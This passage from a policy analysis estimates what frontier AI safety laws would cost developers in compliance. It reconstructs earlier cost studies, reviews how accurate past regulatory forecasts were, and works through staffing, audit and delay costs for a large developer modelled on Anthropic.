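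The sudden rise in costs at $500 million could also discourage a company from growing. A company that keeps 10% of extra revenue as profit would need about $20 million more revenue to pay for the added duties. If it is growing slowly, it might stay just below the threshold. But a company that expects to double its revenue in a year would earn the extra $20 million in about two weeks.

A developer can also avoid the state laws by training a model with less computing power, but customers could then get a weaker model. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* notes that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, have complicated the link between training computation and capability. A company might therefore build a very capable model without crossing the computing threshold. Some proposals would instead cover companies that spend more than a certain amount on AI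 research or computing.

The argument about competition is stronger against the EU rules, because their presumption of systemic risk depends only on computing power and starts at 10^25 FLOP. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* puts the cost of training at 10^26 FLOP at roughly $100 million in 2023, which implies about $10 million for 10^25. If computing prices fell by 30% a year, that $10 million would be about $3.4 million by 2026, and $500,000 of testing and reporting would add about 15% to the cost of the training run. California's vetoed SB 1047, by contrast, combined its computing threshold with a minimum training cost of $100 million.

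Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can't charge for every use of their models, so they may have less revenue to cover compliance costs. Partly for this reason, the state laws exempt small non-profit laboratories from the heavier duties. They don't exempt a company like Meta, because the revenue test includes income from its other businesses. Meyers notes that the EU Act places fewer duties on open-source models in some cases. This exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

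Open-weight developers also have less control after release than companies that run their own models, which can add safeguards later. They cannot recall copies that people have downloaded, so they might have to do more testing before release or keep the weights private. If they withheld the weights, customers would lose a cheaper alternative and competitors would have less reason to cut prices. The indirect cost could then be much larger than the developer's own compliance bill, though it is unclear whether the laws have had this effect.

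### Counting avoided harm as a benefit

Suppose a law costs developers $100 million a year and reduces the expected damage from AI-assisted attacks by $300 million. The net benefit is $200 million. Calling this a cost of minus $200 million would hide that developers pay while the public gains. It could also lead an official to count the $300 million again when listing the law's benefits.

The OECD's guidance covers only costs and leaves benefits to a wider regulatory impact analysis. Many economic studies also cover only costs. The economists who built an index of state compliance costs explain in ProMarket that it measures gross costs and cannot show whether a regulation passes a cost-benefit test. Janßen and colleagues say that their measure of consumer surplus may miss some gains in privacy, so their 32% estimate, even if it is right, does not show that the GDPR did more harm than good.

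GDP forecasts can hide a law's costs by combining them with its benefits. Suppose a frontier AI law reduces GDP by $1 billion by slowing adoption, but also prevents $3 billion in expected damage, $2 billion of which would have reduced GDP. A forecast would show GDP rising by $1 billion. An official should instead report a cost of $1 billion and a benefit of $3 billion.

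## Existing estimates and their record of accuracy

Most published estimates of the cost of AI rules cover companies that use AI or build high-risk systems. *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* is one of the few that cover developers of general-purpose models. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, published it in December 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the Act.

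The Future Society estimated the cost of complying with Article 28b, a European Parliament draft that was stricter than the other proposals then under discussion. The draft would have required developers to test their models with the help of independent experts, document them and maintain a quality management system. The Future Society put the cost at 0.07% of the investment in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, and 1.34% for one trained with 10^24 FLOP. It called these costs negligible and recommended stricter rules than those being considered.

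### Rebuilding the estimate

The estimate for a 10^24 model has three parts, and the published assumptions are detailed enough to reproduce each of them.

For internal evaluation, the developer assigns five extra people for three months. Three are operations and legal officers on €200,000 a year. The other two are researchers on €424,906, the highest salary The Future Society found in a job advertisement for such work:

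(3 × €200,000 + 2 × €424,906) × 3/12 ≈ €362,500

The outside evaluation takes one month and combines several costs. The table converts dollars at about €0.92, the rate that reproduces the published total.

| Part of the outside evaluation | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' time | 10 days at $3,000 | €27,600 |
| Developer's own staff | 1.5 people for one month | €34,400 |
| Evaluator's fixed fees and support staff | Flat sum | €30,000 |
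| Allowance for a second evaluation | 10% chance that the model fails the first | €9,200 |
| **Total** | | **€101,200** |

Technical documents add €30,000 and the quality management system adds €330,000, for a total of €360,000. Both figures are from the top of the ranges in the European Commission's 2021 research on high-risk systems.

The three parts come to about €824,000, or 1.36% of the €60.7 million investment. The published 1.34% is slightly lower, apparently because of rounding.

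A larger model costs more to evaluate. The Future Society assumed that internal evaluation takes a third longer for each tenfold increase in training computation. At 10^26 FLOP, the outside evaluation takes three months instead of one, and the chance of having to repeat it rises to 90%. The total cost is €1.41 million, 1.7 times the figure for a 10^24 model. The assumed investment is 33 times as high, so the cost is a much smaller percentage of investment.

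### Sorting the costs by category

The next table sorts the same costs into the categories that the OECD uses.

| Category | What it includes | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct labour | Internal evaluation team | €362,500 | €644,000 |
| Direct labour | Staff who support the outside evaluators | €37,800 | €195,900 |
| External services | Evaluators' time, fees and support costs | €63,400 | €214,300 |
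| Administrative burden | Technical documents | €30,000 | €30,000 |
| Labour and overheads | Quality management system | €330,000 | €330,000 |
| Equipment and materials | Nothing | €0 | €0 |
| Opportunity cost | Nothing | €0 | €0 |
| **Total** | | **€823,700** | **€1,414,200** |

Nearly half the cost of the "external" evaluation of a 10^26 model goes to the developer's own staff. The split between labour and administrative burden is less certain. Up to €150,000 of the internal team's cost for a 10^24 model is an administrative burden if the team's legal officers spend their time writing up results for a regulator.

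### What the estimate leaves out

Including the missing cost of computing power would change the total little. Running a model eight times through nine agent benchmarks costs about $36,000 at the prices given earlier, which would add 4% to the total for a 10^24 model.

Security costs could matter more. Article 28b required an appropriate level of cybersecurity, but The Future Society assigned no cost to it. The Future Society rightly aimed to count only new costs, but a developer with weak security would have had to spend more. The $10 million of security hardware in the earlier example costs $2.76 million a year, more than The Future Society's entire estimate for a 10^26 model.

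The largest omission is delay. Article 28b would have required developers to comply before putting a model on the market. With a three-month outside evaluation and a 90% chance of a repeat, a 10^26 model would spend an average of 5.7 months under evaluation. At the $4 million a day assumed earlier for a company with Anthropic's revenue in late 2026, that delay would cost about $690 million, more than 400 times the estimated compliance cost. The loss would be smaller if the developer did other launch work during the evaluation, though some delay would still seem very likely, and no AI developer earned that much in 2023.

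Some assumptions make the estimate too high. It includes the full cost of a quality management system for every model, although a developer needs only one system. If four models shared it, the cost of each 10^24 model would fall by about €248,000, or 30%. The estimate also uses San Francisco salaries, which The Future Society puts at two to three times European levels.

The Future Society described its result as an upper bound on the cost of the Act's rules for general-purpose models. It is no longer an upper bound, because the final Act requires developers to report serious incidents, which Article 28b did not. Four outside evaluators working for the full twenty business days that the Code of Practice recommends would also do 80 days of work, while the estimate for a 10^26 model assumes an average of 57, including repeats.

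### How a chip cluster shrinks the percentage

The percentages also depend on what counts as investment in a model. For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, The Future Society assumed 25,000 chips at $12,500 each. Networking and other hardware bring the cost of the cluster to about €413 million, and electricity and a year of staff costs bring the total to €457 million.

This charges the cost of the whole cluster to one OpenAI model, although a developer can reuse the chips to serve customers or train the next model. The Future Society defended its method on the grounds that cloud companies often lacked enough chips for a frontier training run, so developers had to buy their own. It also ignored the lasting value of compliance work, and argued that this treated investments in chips and compliance alike.

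Developers need to buy a cluster to enter the market, so its full price matters when asking who can afford to enter. But training a model uses only part of the cluster's life, so the full price is a poor basis for estimating how much compliance adds to the model's cost. If the chips last four years and training takes three months, the model uses one-sixteenth of the cluster's life.

| Training computation | Compliance cost | Share of investment, whole cluster | Share of investment, one-sixteenth of the cluster |
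|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | €0.82 million | 1.36% | 1.93% |
| GPT-4, about 2 × 10^25 FLOP | €1.03 million | 0.23% | 1.49% |
| 10^26 FLOP | €1.41 million | 0.07% | 0.82% |

The figure for a 10^26 model rises almost twelvefold but is still below 1%. The estimate therefore supports the claim that the compliance costs it includes are a small part of a frontier developer's budget, but not the broader claim that the rules would cost almost nothing, because that depends on the costs of security and delay.

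### A start-up where compliance cost more than research

*Why Compliance Costs of AI Commercialization May Be Holding Start-Ups Back*, an article in the Kennedy School Review, puts PerceptIn's compliance costs at 2.3 times its research and development costs. PerceptIn is a Californian company, founded in 2016, that makes small self-driving vehicles. The article uses the OECD's guidance and first-hand experience of the company.

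The figure comes from three projects:

- **China.** No regulation set out how to test the vehicles, so PerceptIn designed its own tests to win approval. It spent $25,000 a month simulating road conditions, or $300,000 a year, none of which was in its budget.
- **A European city.** Officials asked for a plan to reduce risks in 40 scenarios. PerceptIn had budgeted 20 days of staff time and $10,000. The work took 400 days and cost $200,000.
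- **Japan.** PerceptIn spent more than two years and $500,000 on promotion, preparing materials and marketing, partly to persuade the transport ministry to grant a permit.

These costs average about $333,000 per project, although Kennedy School Review gives $344,000. Average research and development costs were about $150,000.

Some of this spending would probably not count as a cost of regulation. A company selling driverless vehicles has to test them whether or not a government requires it, and a marketing campaign can win customers as well as permits. If only half of the Japanese spending were due to regulation, the average would fall to $250,000, which is still a very heavy burden at 1.7 times spending on research and development.

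The two estimates are close in absolute terms. PerceptIn's three projects cost $1 million in total, compared with about $450,000 of research and development. The Future Society put compliance for GPT-4 at about €1 million, compared with an investment of €457 million. Most of the gap between 0.2% and 230% therefore comes from company size.

A simulation in Kennedy School Review illustrates the effect of company size. When fixed compliance costs triple, a start-up's operating margin falls from 13% of revenue to −7%, which implies that those costs were 10% of revenue before the increase. For a company with 1,000 times the revenue and the same fixed costs, the margin would fall by only 0.02 percentage points.

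PerceptIn also faced a different type of rule. It needed permission in each place where it operated, and each government asked for different evidence. A frontier developer doesn't need a permit before each release and can publish one transparency report for a model used in thousands of cities. PerceptIn's experience is a better guide to what could happen if states began to require separate approvals.

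The European project also shows how far a budget can fall short when nobody knows what a regulator will accept. Staff time cost $500 a day, as planned. The whole error was in the number of days, which turned out to be 20 times the number budgeted.

### Official hours and language models

Rinehart looked for a similar error in official estimates. In March 2025 he asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers at companies covered by new rules and estimate how many hours compliance would take. He compared their answers with economists' estimates for California's new privacy rules.

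Those rules require some businesses to assess the risks of processing personal data. They also require businesses that use automated systems for important decisions, such as hiring, to tell people and let them opt out.

| Duty | Official estimate | Claude and Grok | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment, first year | 120 hours | 400 to 580 hours | 90 to 250 hours |
| Risk assessment, each later year | 18 to 36 hours | 150 to 240 hours | 40 to 150 hours |
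| Automated decisions, first year | 240 to 360 hours | 450 to 730 hours | 80 to 300 hours |

Rinehart concluded that the models "consistently predicted much higher compliance costs" than the official sources. The table does not quite support this, because ChatGPT's lowest first-year estimates for both duties were below the official ones, as was its estimate for the Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule.

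The case is stronger for later years. All three models estimated that risk assessments would take more time after the first year than the economists had assumed. This is plausible, because a business that changes how it uses data has to revise its assessment.

But none of the models' estimates was a measurement. Asking a model to play a compliance officer may lead it to repeat the caution that compliance officers express in writing. The three models were also trained on much of the same text, so their estimates are not independent. Rinehart called all the estimates "heroic" and offered the models' answers as a gut check. A better test would compare both sets of hours with time records from businesses that have done the work.

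### A ten-year total that is too high

Rinehart also estimated that the risk assessments would cost all the affected businesses a total of $4 billion to $7 billion over ten years, with future costs discounted at 2% a year.

The annual figures he quotes give a much lower result. California's economists expected costs of $207 million in the first year and $31 million to $62 million in each later year:

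- Low estimate: $207 million + 9 × $31 million = $486 million
- High estimate: $207 million + 9 × $62 million = $765 million

Discounting at 2% reduces this to roughly $450 million to $700 million, about a tenth of the published total. For the rules on automated decisions, the annual figures come to about $1.8 billion to $2.8 billion after discounting, but Rinehart gives $18 billion to $28 billion. Both published totals are almost exactly ten times too high, so the most likely explanation is a misplaced factor of ten.

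The totals he calculated from the hours the language models estimated appear to contain the same error. For the risk assessments, he reports $47 billion to $74 billion based on Claude's and Grok's estimates, but the hours they gave imply about $5 billion to $7 billion. He also says these totals are ten times the official ones, but his calculation assumes that all 52,326 businesses under the privacy law must comply, while the official figure averages scenarios in which 25%, 50% or 100% must. If both calculations include all the businesses, the ratio is about six.

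Even the corrected total depends mostly on how many businesses the rule covers. The official first-year cost per business is 120 hours at $56.40, or $6,768. If five frontier developers each did the same work, they would spend about $34,000 in total at that wage, or about $140,000 at $233 an hour. A state-wide total for a privacy law is therefore of little use in estimating the total for a frontier AI law.

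Cybersecurity audits account for about $2.0 billion of the $3.4 billion in first-year costs that California estimated for its new privacy rules. This part of the estimate is more relevant to frontier developers than the rest, because audits could also be the largest cost of a state AI law.

### Errors in official paperwork estimates

American agencies have long had to estimate how much time their forms take to complete. Rinehart cites *Paperwork Reduction Act* (2018), in which GAO, Congress's auditor, reviewed the 50 largest estimates from each of four agencies.

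The arithmetic errors made some estimates too low and others too high. The Agriculture Department's estimate for food labels put the cost of record-keeping at $192.9 million in its text and $358.7 million in its summary table. GAO calculated from the department's own assumptions that the correct figure was $463.2 million. A health agency overestimated the time for one set of rules by about 12.8 million hours because of two mathematical errors.

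Small mistakes in the estimated time per form can have a large effect on the total. The Transportation Department left out 30 seconds of a vehicle inspection, which reduced its annual estimate by about 450,000 hours.

Other problems mostly made costs look too low. Of the 200 estimates, 76 gave hours but no dollar cost, and the Commerce Department later did the same for AI developers. Only 35 of the 119 estimates for work that employees would do included benefits such as paid leave and insurance. For one food assistance programme, adding benefits at 33% of wages would have raised the cost of state employees' time from $356 million to $474 million.

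Agencies often relied on their own judgement when they had no data, and the public rarely corrected them. Only 10 of 161 notices inviting comments received any about the estimated burden. In two of those cases the agency raised its estimate. The Agriculture Department increased one part of its estimate for organic food producers from one hour to ten, after a trade association said that developing a label and getting it approved took 10 to 60 hours. Transportation officials told GAO that they assumed an estimate was accurate if nobody commented on it.

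The review mainly checked calculations and methods. It did not measure how long people actually spent on the forms, so it cannot show whether official estimates are too low on average. Trebbi and colleagues' comparison of compliance hours with agencies' predictions is better evidence, and it suggests no large average error in either direction.

Agencies have since fixed some of these faults. By February 2026, GAO had marked nine of its eleven recommendations as implemented, and agencies now have federal guidance to include benefits in wages.

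### Predicted and actual costs of earlier rules

Researchers have compared predicted costs with actual costs mainly for environmental and workplace safety rules. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) compared regulators' forecasts for 25 rules with later studies of the actual costs. It counted a forecast as accurate if the actual cost was within 25% of it, or within the forecast's own range.

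| Measure | Too high | Accurate | Too low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 12 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Cost per unit of pollution reduced | 12 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Amount of pollution reduced | 9 | 10 | 4 | 2 |

Regulators overestimated total costs six times as often as they underestimated them. Harrington and colleagues give several reasons.

Firms found cheaper ways to comply than regulators had expected. When the United States limited sulphur dioxide from power stations, analysts assumed that equipment for cleaning exhaust gases would remove 80% to 85% of the pollutant, but it typically removed about 95%. Operators also discovered that old boilers could burn much more low-sulphur coal than engineers had thought possible.

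Industry spent far less than forecast to meet a 1976 standard for coke ovens, mainly because many firms did not fully comply. The low cost was hardly a success, because the public also got less protection.

**Changes to the rule.** Agencies often weaken a proposal after hearing from industry but do not always update the cost estimate.

Some estimates give the most a rule could cost rather than its probable cost. An agency can produce such an estimate by accident when it relies on old data about the equipment firms already have.

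Firms complain when a regulator underestimates their costs but have little reason to complain about an overestimate, so underestimates are more likely to be corrected.

Several of these could apply to frontier AI. Automation may make testing and reporting cheaper than expected, as innovation cut costs for power stations. A company that signs the EU Code but delays the work will spend less than forecast, as the owners of the coke ovens did. An estimate based on the July 2025 version of California's SB 53 would have included the cost of audits that legislators later removed.

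Later studies found a weaker tendency to overestimate costs. Simpson (2011), in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*, reviewed ten surveys that compared forecast costs with actual costs. In a 2005 survey by the White House budget office, 16 of 40 forecasts were too high, 12 were too low and 12 were about right. Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, made 34 new comparisons and found a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits.

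Simpson, an economist at the US Environmental Protection Agency, also showed that forecasts can be too high most of the time without being too high on average. Suppose a regulator predicts that each of four rules will cost $10 million. Three turn out to cost $6 million and one costs $22 million. The regulator overestimated the cost of three rules, but the average cost was $10 million, as predicted. The average ratio of predicted to actual cost is nevertheless 1.36, which misleadingly looks like a 36% overestimate.

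He tested for bias using the 18 cases with suitable data and could not reject the possibility that the forecasts were right on average, though a test on so few cases could easily miss a moderate bias. More importantly, he found that individual forecasts were often far from the actual cost. Giving a wide enough range therefore matters more than adjusting for a general bias when estimating the cost of a single AI law.

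Harrington and colleagues compared only direct costs, and they note that regulators' estimates normally leave out disrupted production and senior managers' time. So a record of overestimating equipment costs is not evidence that regulators would also overestimate the cost of delaying an AI model.

### Who makes the estimate

Industry's cost forecasts have been less accurate than regulators'. Simpson describes a 1997 study of 12 rules in which every forecast was too high and 11 were more than double the actual cost. Most of the forecasts came from industry.

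The OECD warns that industry has an incentive to overstate a rule's costs, and that consumer and civil society groups that want the rule may underestimate its costs or exaggerate its benefits. It recommends using several sources and checking the components of each estimate.

Checking the components is useful because an estimate's bias may lie in which costs it includes. The Future Society wanted stricter rules, yet it assumed high salaries and that most of the largest models would fail their first evaluation. Those assumptions raised its total, but the costs it left out lowered it by far more. Kennedy School Review wanted to draw attention to the burden on start-ups. PerceptIn may well have spent everything the article reports, but the article made the burden look heavier by counting a whole marketing campaign as compliance.

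Even a neutral analyst who adds up costs task by task will tend to underestimate the total because, as the OECD explains, nobody's working day divides completely into tasks. If a compliance officer is paid for 2,000 hours a year but only 1,600 can be matched to particular tasks, the estimate misses a fifth of her cost. For a team that does little except compliance work, it is better to start with the cost of the whole team.

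The OECD also tells governments to check their forecasts once a rule is in force, because firms then know what compliance takes. It advises waiting until firms have fully implemented the rule, but not so long that the results come too late to improve it, so no useful check is possible for the Illinois audits before 2028.

### The audits that cost far more than expected

The best-known underestimate of an audit requirement's cost followed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Section 404 requires managers of listed companies to report each year on the controls that keep their accounts accurate, and requires an outside auditor to examine those controls. Congress later exempted smaller companies from the audit requirement.

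In 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission estimated that the managers' part would cost an average of $91,000 per company a year. It left out the auditors' fees. Two years later Financial Executives International, an association of finance managers, surveyed 217 companies with average revenue of $5 billion. Their first year of compliance had cost an average of $4.36 million:

- $1.34 million for their own staff
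- $1.72 million for consultants, software and other outside costs
- $1.30 million in additional fees to their auditors

Excluding auditors' fees, the survey put the cost at $3.06 million, about 34 times the official estimate. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the official average included thousands of smaller companies and the survey came from a group whose members paid these costs. But those differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

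Costs were high in large part because nobody knew how much checking was enough. Auditors who feared blame for missing a problem tested large numbers of minor controls, and companies had to document procedures they had never written down. Costs fell with experience, to an average of $3.8 million in the association's survey of the second year. In 2007 regulators replaced the auditing standard with one that let auditors concentrate on the biggest risks. The Commission later found that the average cost fell 19% after the reform, from $2.87 million to $2.33 million.

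Illinois has also not specified how much checking its auditors must do. If the $375,000 assumed earlier for an Illinois audit were too low by the same factor of 34, the audit would cost about $12.6 million. That is 2.5% of revenue for a developer just past the $500 million threshold, and about 0.02% for one with $68 billion in revenue.

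## A worked estimate for one large developer

The estimate below covers the first-year cost of a frontier AI law to a developer that crosses every threshold in the EU and state laws and releases three major models that year. It compares three kinds of law with having no such law. The developer is modelled on Anthropic because the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October for its planned share sale, made its finances public.

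### Staff, computing and training costs

Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Each cost an average of $106,920 a month in the third quarter (Kabir, 2026, *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*), or about $1.28 million a year.

Share awards, which are not cash, made up $1.1 billion of the quarter's $1.7 billion in staff costs, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (杨, 2026). The other $600 million went to salaries, bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes. Annualized, that is about $453,000 per employee, or $226 an hour, which is close enough to the $233 used in earlier examples to keep using $233. With share awards, the average is $642 an hour.

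According to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, an annual rate of close to $40 billion. That spending covers both research and serving customers, and the estimate assumes that a quarter of it, $10 billion a year, goes to research.

That assumption is not fully consistent with the 44% profit margin used earlier to value delay. If only three-quarters of the computing serves customers, paying for that share leaves about 56% of revenue, and a day's delay would cost about $5.2 million rather than $4 million. The estimate still uses $4 million, which may therefore be too low.

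*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates that GPT-4's training run cost $40 million, counting energy and the part of the hardware's life that the final run used up. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, shows that the cost of the most expensive run has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4, which implies about $400 million. The figure could be higher, because Epoch AI found that costs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, and at that rate a run in July 2026 would cost about $700 million.

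Three training runs at $400 million each come to 12% of the assumed research budget. Epoch AI estimated that final training runs took roughly 10% of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024, so the two assumptions are at least consistent.

### Three kinds of law

- **Law A (reporting)** requires a safety framework, a report on each model, incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use, much as California does.
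- **Law B (audit)** adds outside evaluation of each model and an annual audit, combining parts of the EU Code and the Illinois act.
- **Law C (approval)** adds a regulator's permission before each release, as the MONITOR Act would.

The estimate applies each law to two developers of the same size. One has a full safety programme and already pays outsiders to test two of its three models. The other has a small programme and does little of this work. Giving both the same revenue isolates the effect of existing practice on cost, though the second developer is somewhat artificial because no company with Anthropic's revenue is known to do so little.

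The first table gives the central estimate of added staff hours.

| Task | Full programme | Small programme | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the law, writing or revising a framework | 600 | 3,000 | Assumed |
| Three transparency reports | 180 | 900 | Assumed |
| Quarterly summaries of internal use | 332 | 332 | Sourced: Commerce Department's figure for similar reports |
| Five incident reports | 200 | 200 | Assumed |
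| Employees' concerns and board briefings | 156 | 636 | Assumed |
| **Law A** | **1,468** | **5,068** | |
| Supplying records to the auditor | 400 | 400 | Assumed |
| Supporting outside evaluators | 250 | 750 | Sourced: The Future Society, 1.5 people for a month per test |
| Testing in-house | 1,333 | 13,333 | Sourced: The Future Society; the full programme's 10% share is assumed |
| **Law B** | **3,451** | **19,551** | |
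| Three applications for approval | 3,000 | 3,000 | Assumed |
| **Law C** | **6,451** | **22,551** | |

Law B includes in-house testing because a developer without its own testers would struggle to answer an outside evaluator's questions or fix what the evaluator found. The Future Society assumed that five people would work for about five months on each model trained with 10^26 FLOP. The developer with a full programme needs a tenth of those hours, to test for risks that its own policy doesn't cover, such as harmful manipulation.

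The next table gives the other inputs. Where it shows a single value, the estimate uses that value in all three cases.

| Input | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | | $68 billion | | Sourced: Anthropic's third quarter, times four |
| Major models a year | | 3 | | Assumed |
| Cash cost of an hour's work | | $233 | | Assumed; the filing implies $226 |
| Staff hours | Half | As above | Three times | Assumed |
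| Added overheads | | None | | Assumed: few new staff |
| Legal advice | $50,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 | Assumed |
| Outside tests of one model | $160,000 | $200,000 | $400,000 | Assumed |
| Audit | $200,000 | $375,000 | $1.8 million | Assumed |
| Computing to test one model | $4,400 | $36,000 | $360,000 | Low and central sourced from Hugging Face, high assumed |
| Whole security programme, per year | | $12.1 million | | Assumed: $10 million of hardware and 20 staff |
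| Share of security charged to Law A, full / small programme | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 10% / 25% | Assumed |
| Share charged to Laws B and C, full / small programme | 0% / 25% | 10% / 50% | 25% / 100% | Assumed |
| Delay from each added outside test | None | 7 days | 28 days | Assumed; the high value is the EU Code's recommended access period |
| Wait for approval, per release | 7 days | 30 days | 60 days | Assumed; the high value is the limit in a 1938 US drug law |
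| Cost of a day's delay | | $4 million | | Revenue sourced, other parts assumed |
| Regulator's fee, Laws A and B | None | $400,000 | $1 million | Assumed |
| Regulator's fee, Law C | $2 million | $4 million | $10 million | Assumed |

Law A causes no delay. Neither Law A nor Law B sets a minimum standard of security, but Law B's auditor would check whether the security measures in the developer's framework exist. A developer that has described measures it lacks would need to buy them.

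### The results

All amounts are in millions of dollars for one year. "Cash" is the sum of the four columns before it, calculated before rounding. Opportunity cost is the profit lost to delay. Transfers are the regulator's fees.

| Developer and law | Case | Administrative burden | Direct labour | Equipment and materials | External services | **Cash** | Opportunity cost | Transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
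| Full programme, A | Low | 0.17 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | **0.22** | 0 | 0 |
| | Central | 0.34 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | **0.44** | 0 | 0.4 |
| | High | 1.03 | 0.93 | 0.28 | 0.30 | **2.53** | 0 | 1 |
| Full programme, B | Low | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.41 | **0.81** | 0 | 0 |
| | Central | 0.44 | 1.30 | 0.29 | 0.68 | **2.70** | 28 | 0.4 |
| | High | 1.31 | 3.44 | 0.80 | 2.90 | **8.44** | 112 | 1 |
| Full programme, C | Low | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.41 | **1.16** | 84 | 2 |
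| | Central | 1.13 | 1.30 | 0.29 | 0.68 | **3.40** | 388 | 4 |
| | High | 3.40 | 3.44 | 0.80 | 2.90 | **10.54** | 832 | 10 |
| Small programme, A | Low | 0.59 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | **0.64** | 0 | 0 |
| | Central | 1.18 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | **1.28** | 0 | 0.4 |
| | High | 3.54 | 2.33 | 0.69 | 0.30 | **6.86** | 0 | 1 |
| Small programme, B | Low | 0.64 | 3.97 | 0.70 | 0.73 | **6.04** | 0 | 0 |
| | Central | 1.27 | 7.94 | 1.49 | 1.08 | **11.78** | 84 | 0.4 |
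| | High | 3.82 | 19.16 | 3.84 | 3.30 | **30.13** | 336 | 1 |
| Small programme, C | Low | 0.99 | 3.97 | 0.70 | 0.73 | **6.39** | 84 | 2 |
| | Central | 1.97 | 7.94 | 1.49 | 1.08 | **12.48** | 444 | 4 |
| | High | 5.92 | 19.16 | 3.84 | 3.30 | **32.22** | 1,056 | 10 |

For the developer with a full programme, the high case for external services also includes $400,000 for price increases on the two tests it was already buying.

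A developer's own bill, as opposed to the cost to society, is the sum of the last three columns.

The cash costs are small when measured in employees. Under Law A, a developer with a full programme spends slightly less than the average cash cost of one Anthropic employee. Under Law B, it uses the time of fewer than four of its 5,300 staff, including two in security. A developer with a small programme needs the time of about 20 people to comply with Law B.

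These staff costs are plausible compared with Trebbi and Zhang's estimate that firms spend an average of 1.34% of wages on complying with regulation. At that rate, Anthropic, with cash pay of about $2.4 billion a year, would spend $32 million a year on all regulation. Staff time under Law B costs $1.7 million with a full programme and $9.2 million with a small one.

### The largest category under each law

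Under Law A, administrative burden makes up 77% of cash costs with a full programme and 92% with a small one. Legal advice makes up the rest.

Under Law B, opportunity cost is the largest category if evaluation delays a release at all, but GovAI's study offers no strong evidence that evaluation causes delays. Without a delay, direct labour is the largest category for both developers.

Although the law's purpose is to make developers hire outsiders, external services account for only a quarter of cash costs with a full security programme, and they aren't the largest item. If the official charges no security spending to the law, external services become the developer's largest cash cost, at $675,000 out of about $1.5 million.

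**Law C.** The opportunity cost of waiting for permission makes up 98% of the central estimate of total cost with a full programme and 96% with a small one.

A developer's existing safety practices affect its costs much less under Law C than under Law B. Having a small safety programme instead of a strong one raises the cash cost of Law B more than fourfold, because the developer has to build what a strong programme already includes. It raises the total cost of Law C by only 16%, because a strong programme doesn't shorten the wait for the regulator. A government that wants developers to invest in safety early could let those with strong programmes skip the queue, much as the EU Code exempts some models from outside evaluation.

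### Changing one input at a time

The table shows how much the developer's total cost changes from the central estimate for Law B when a single input changes.

| Input | Range, full / small programme | Change, full programme | Change, small programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff hours | Half to three times | −$0.4 million to +$1.6 million | −$2.3 million to +$9.1 million |
| Price of the audit | $200,000 to $1.8 million | −$0.2 million to +$1.4 million | −$0.2 million to +$1.4 million |
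| Share of security charged to the law | 0–25% / 25–100% | −$1.2 million to +$1.8 million | −$3.0 million to +$6.0 million |
| Total days of delay | 0–28 / 0–84 | −$28 million to +$84 million | −$84 million to +$252 million |

The number of days of delay affects the total most, almost 30 times as much as the next most influential input. Among the cash costs, the share of security costs matters most when the programme is full, and staff hours matter most when it is small. The price of the audit, which has attracted much of the debate, has the least effect.

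If the audit overran its budget by as much as audits did after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, it would cost $12.6 million, more than all of either developer's other cash items combined. The overrun would still cost only about as much as three days of delay.

Two choices outside the table can matter more than the audit price.

The first is how to count pay. Valuing staff time at $642 an hour instead of $233 adds about $3 million to the cost of Law B if the developer has a full programme and about $16 million if it has a small one. These increases are probably upper limits, since compliance specialists may receive smaller share awards.

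The other is the base case. The Future Society treated its five-person test team as an addition to the testing that developers already did. Counting the whole team, instead of a tenth of it, as an added cost for a developer with a full testing programme would add 12,000 hours, or $2.8 million, and double the cash cost of Law B.

A careless official could make a much larger error by charging Law B for safety research that no law requires. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports the company's own estimate for one week. If that week was typical and research computing costs $10 billion a year, the 6% share comes to about $600 million a year. Much of this presumably pays for research that no law requires. Charging just 5% of it to Law B would add $30 million and make the cash cost twelve times as high.

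Anthropic's voluntary safety work may also grow. According to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), Anthropic warned in the amended filing that it may "imminently" meet its own policy's definition of research dramatically accelerated by AI. That would trigger extra safety rules under the policy, and any that overlapped with a law would reduce the cost the law adds.

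### When delay costs more than everything else

Dividing the cash costs by the daily cost of delay gives the number of days of delay that would cost the same amount. This number is the year's total across all three releases. The table uses the central estimates of the cash costs and two daily costs of delay: $4 million for a developer that waits alone, and about $1.5 million for one whose rivals all wait equally long.

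| Law | Full programme, waits alone | Full programme, all wait | Small programme, waits alone | Small programme, all wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 days | 0.3 days | 0.3 days | 0.9 days |
| B | 0.7 days | 1.8 days | 2.9 days | 7.9 days |
| C | 0.8 days | 2.3 days | 3.1 days | 8.3 days |

With a full programme, Law B's cash costs equal the profit from about 16 hours of sales of a new model. Setting every cash item to its high value makes little difference. It raises the threshold for Law C with a small programme to about eight days, or less than three days per release.

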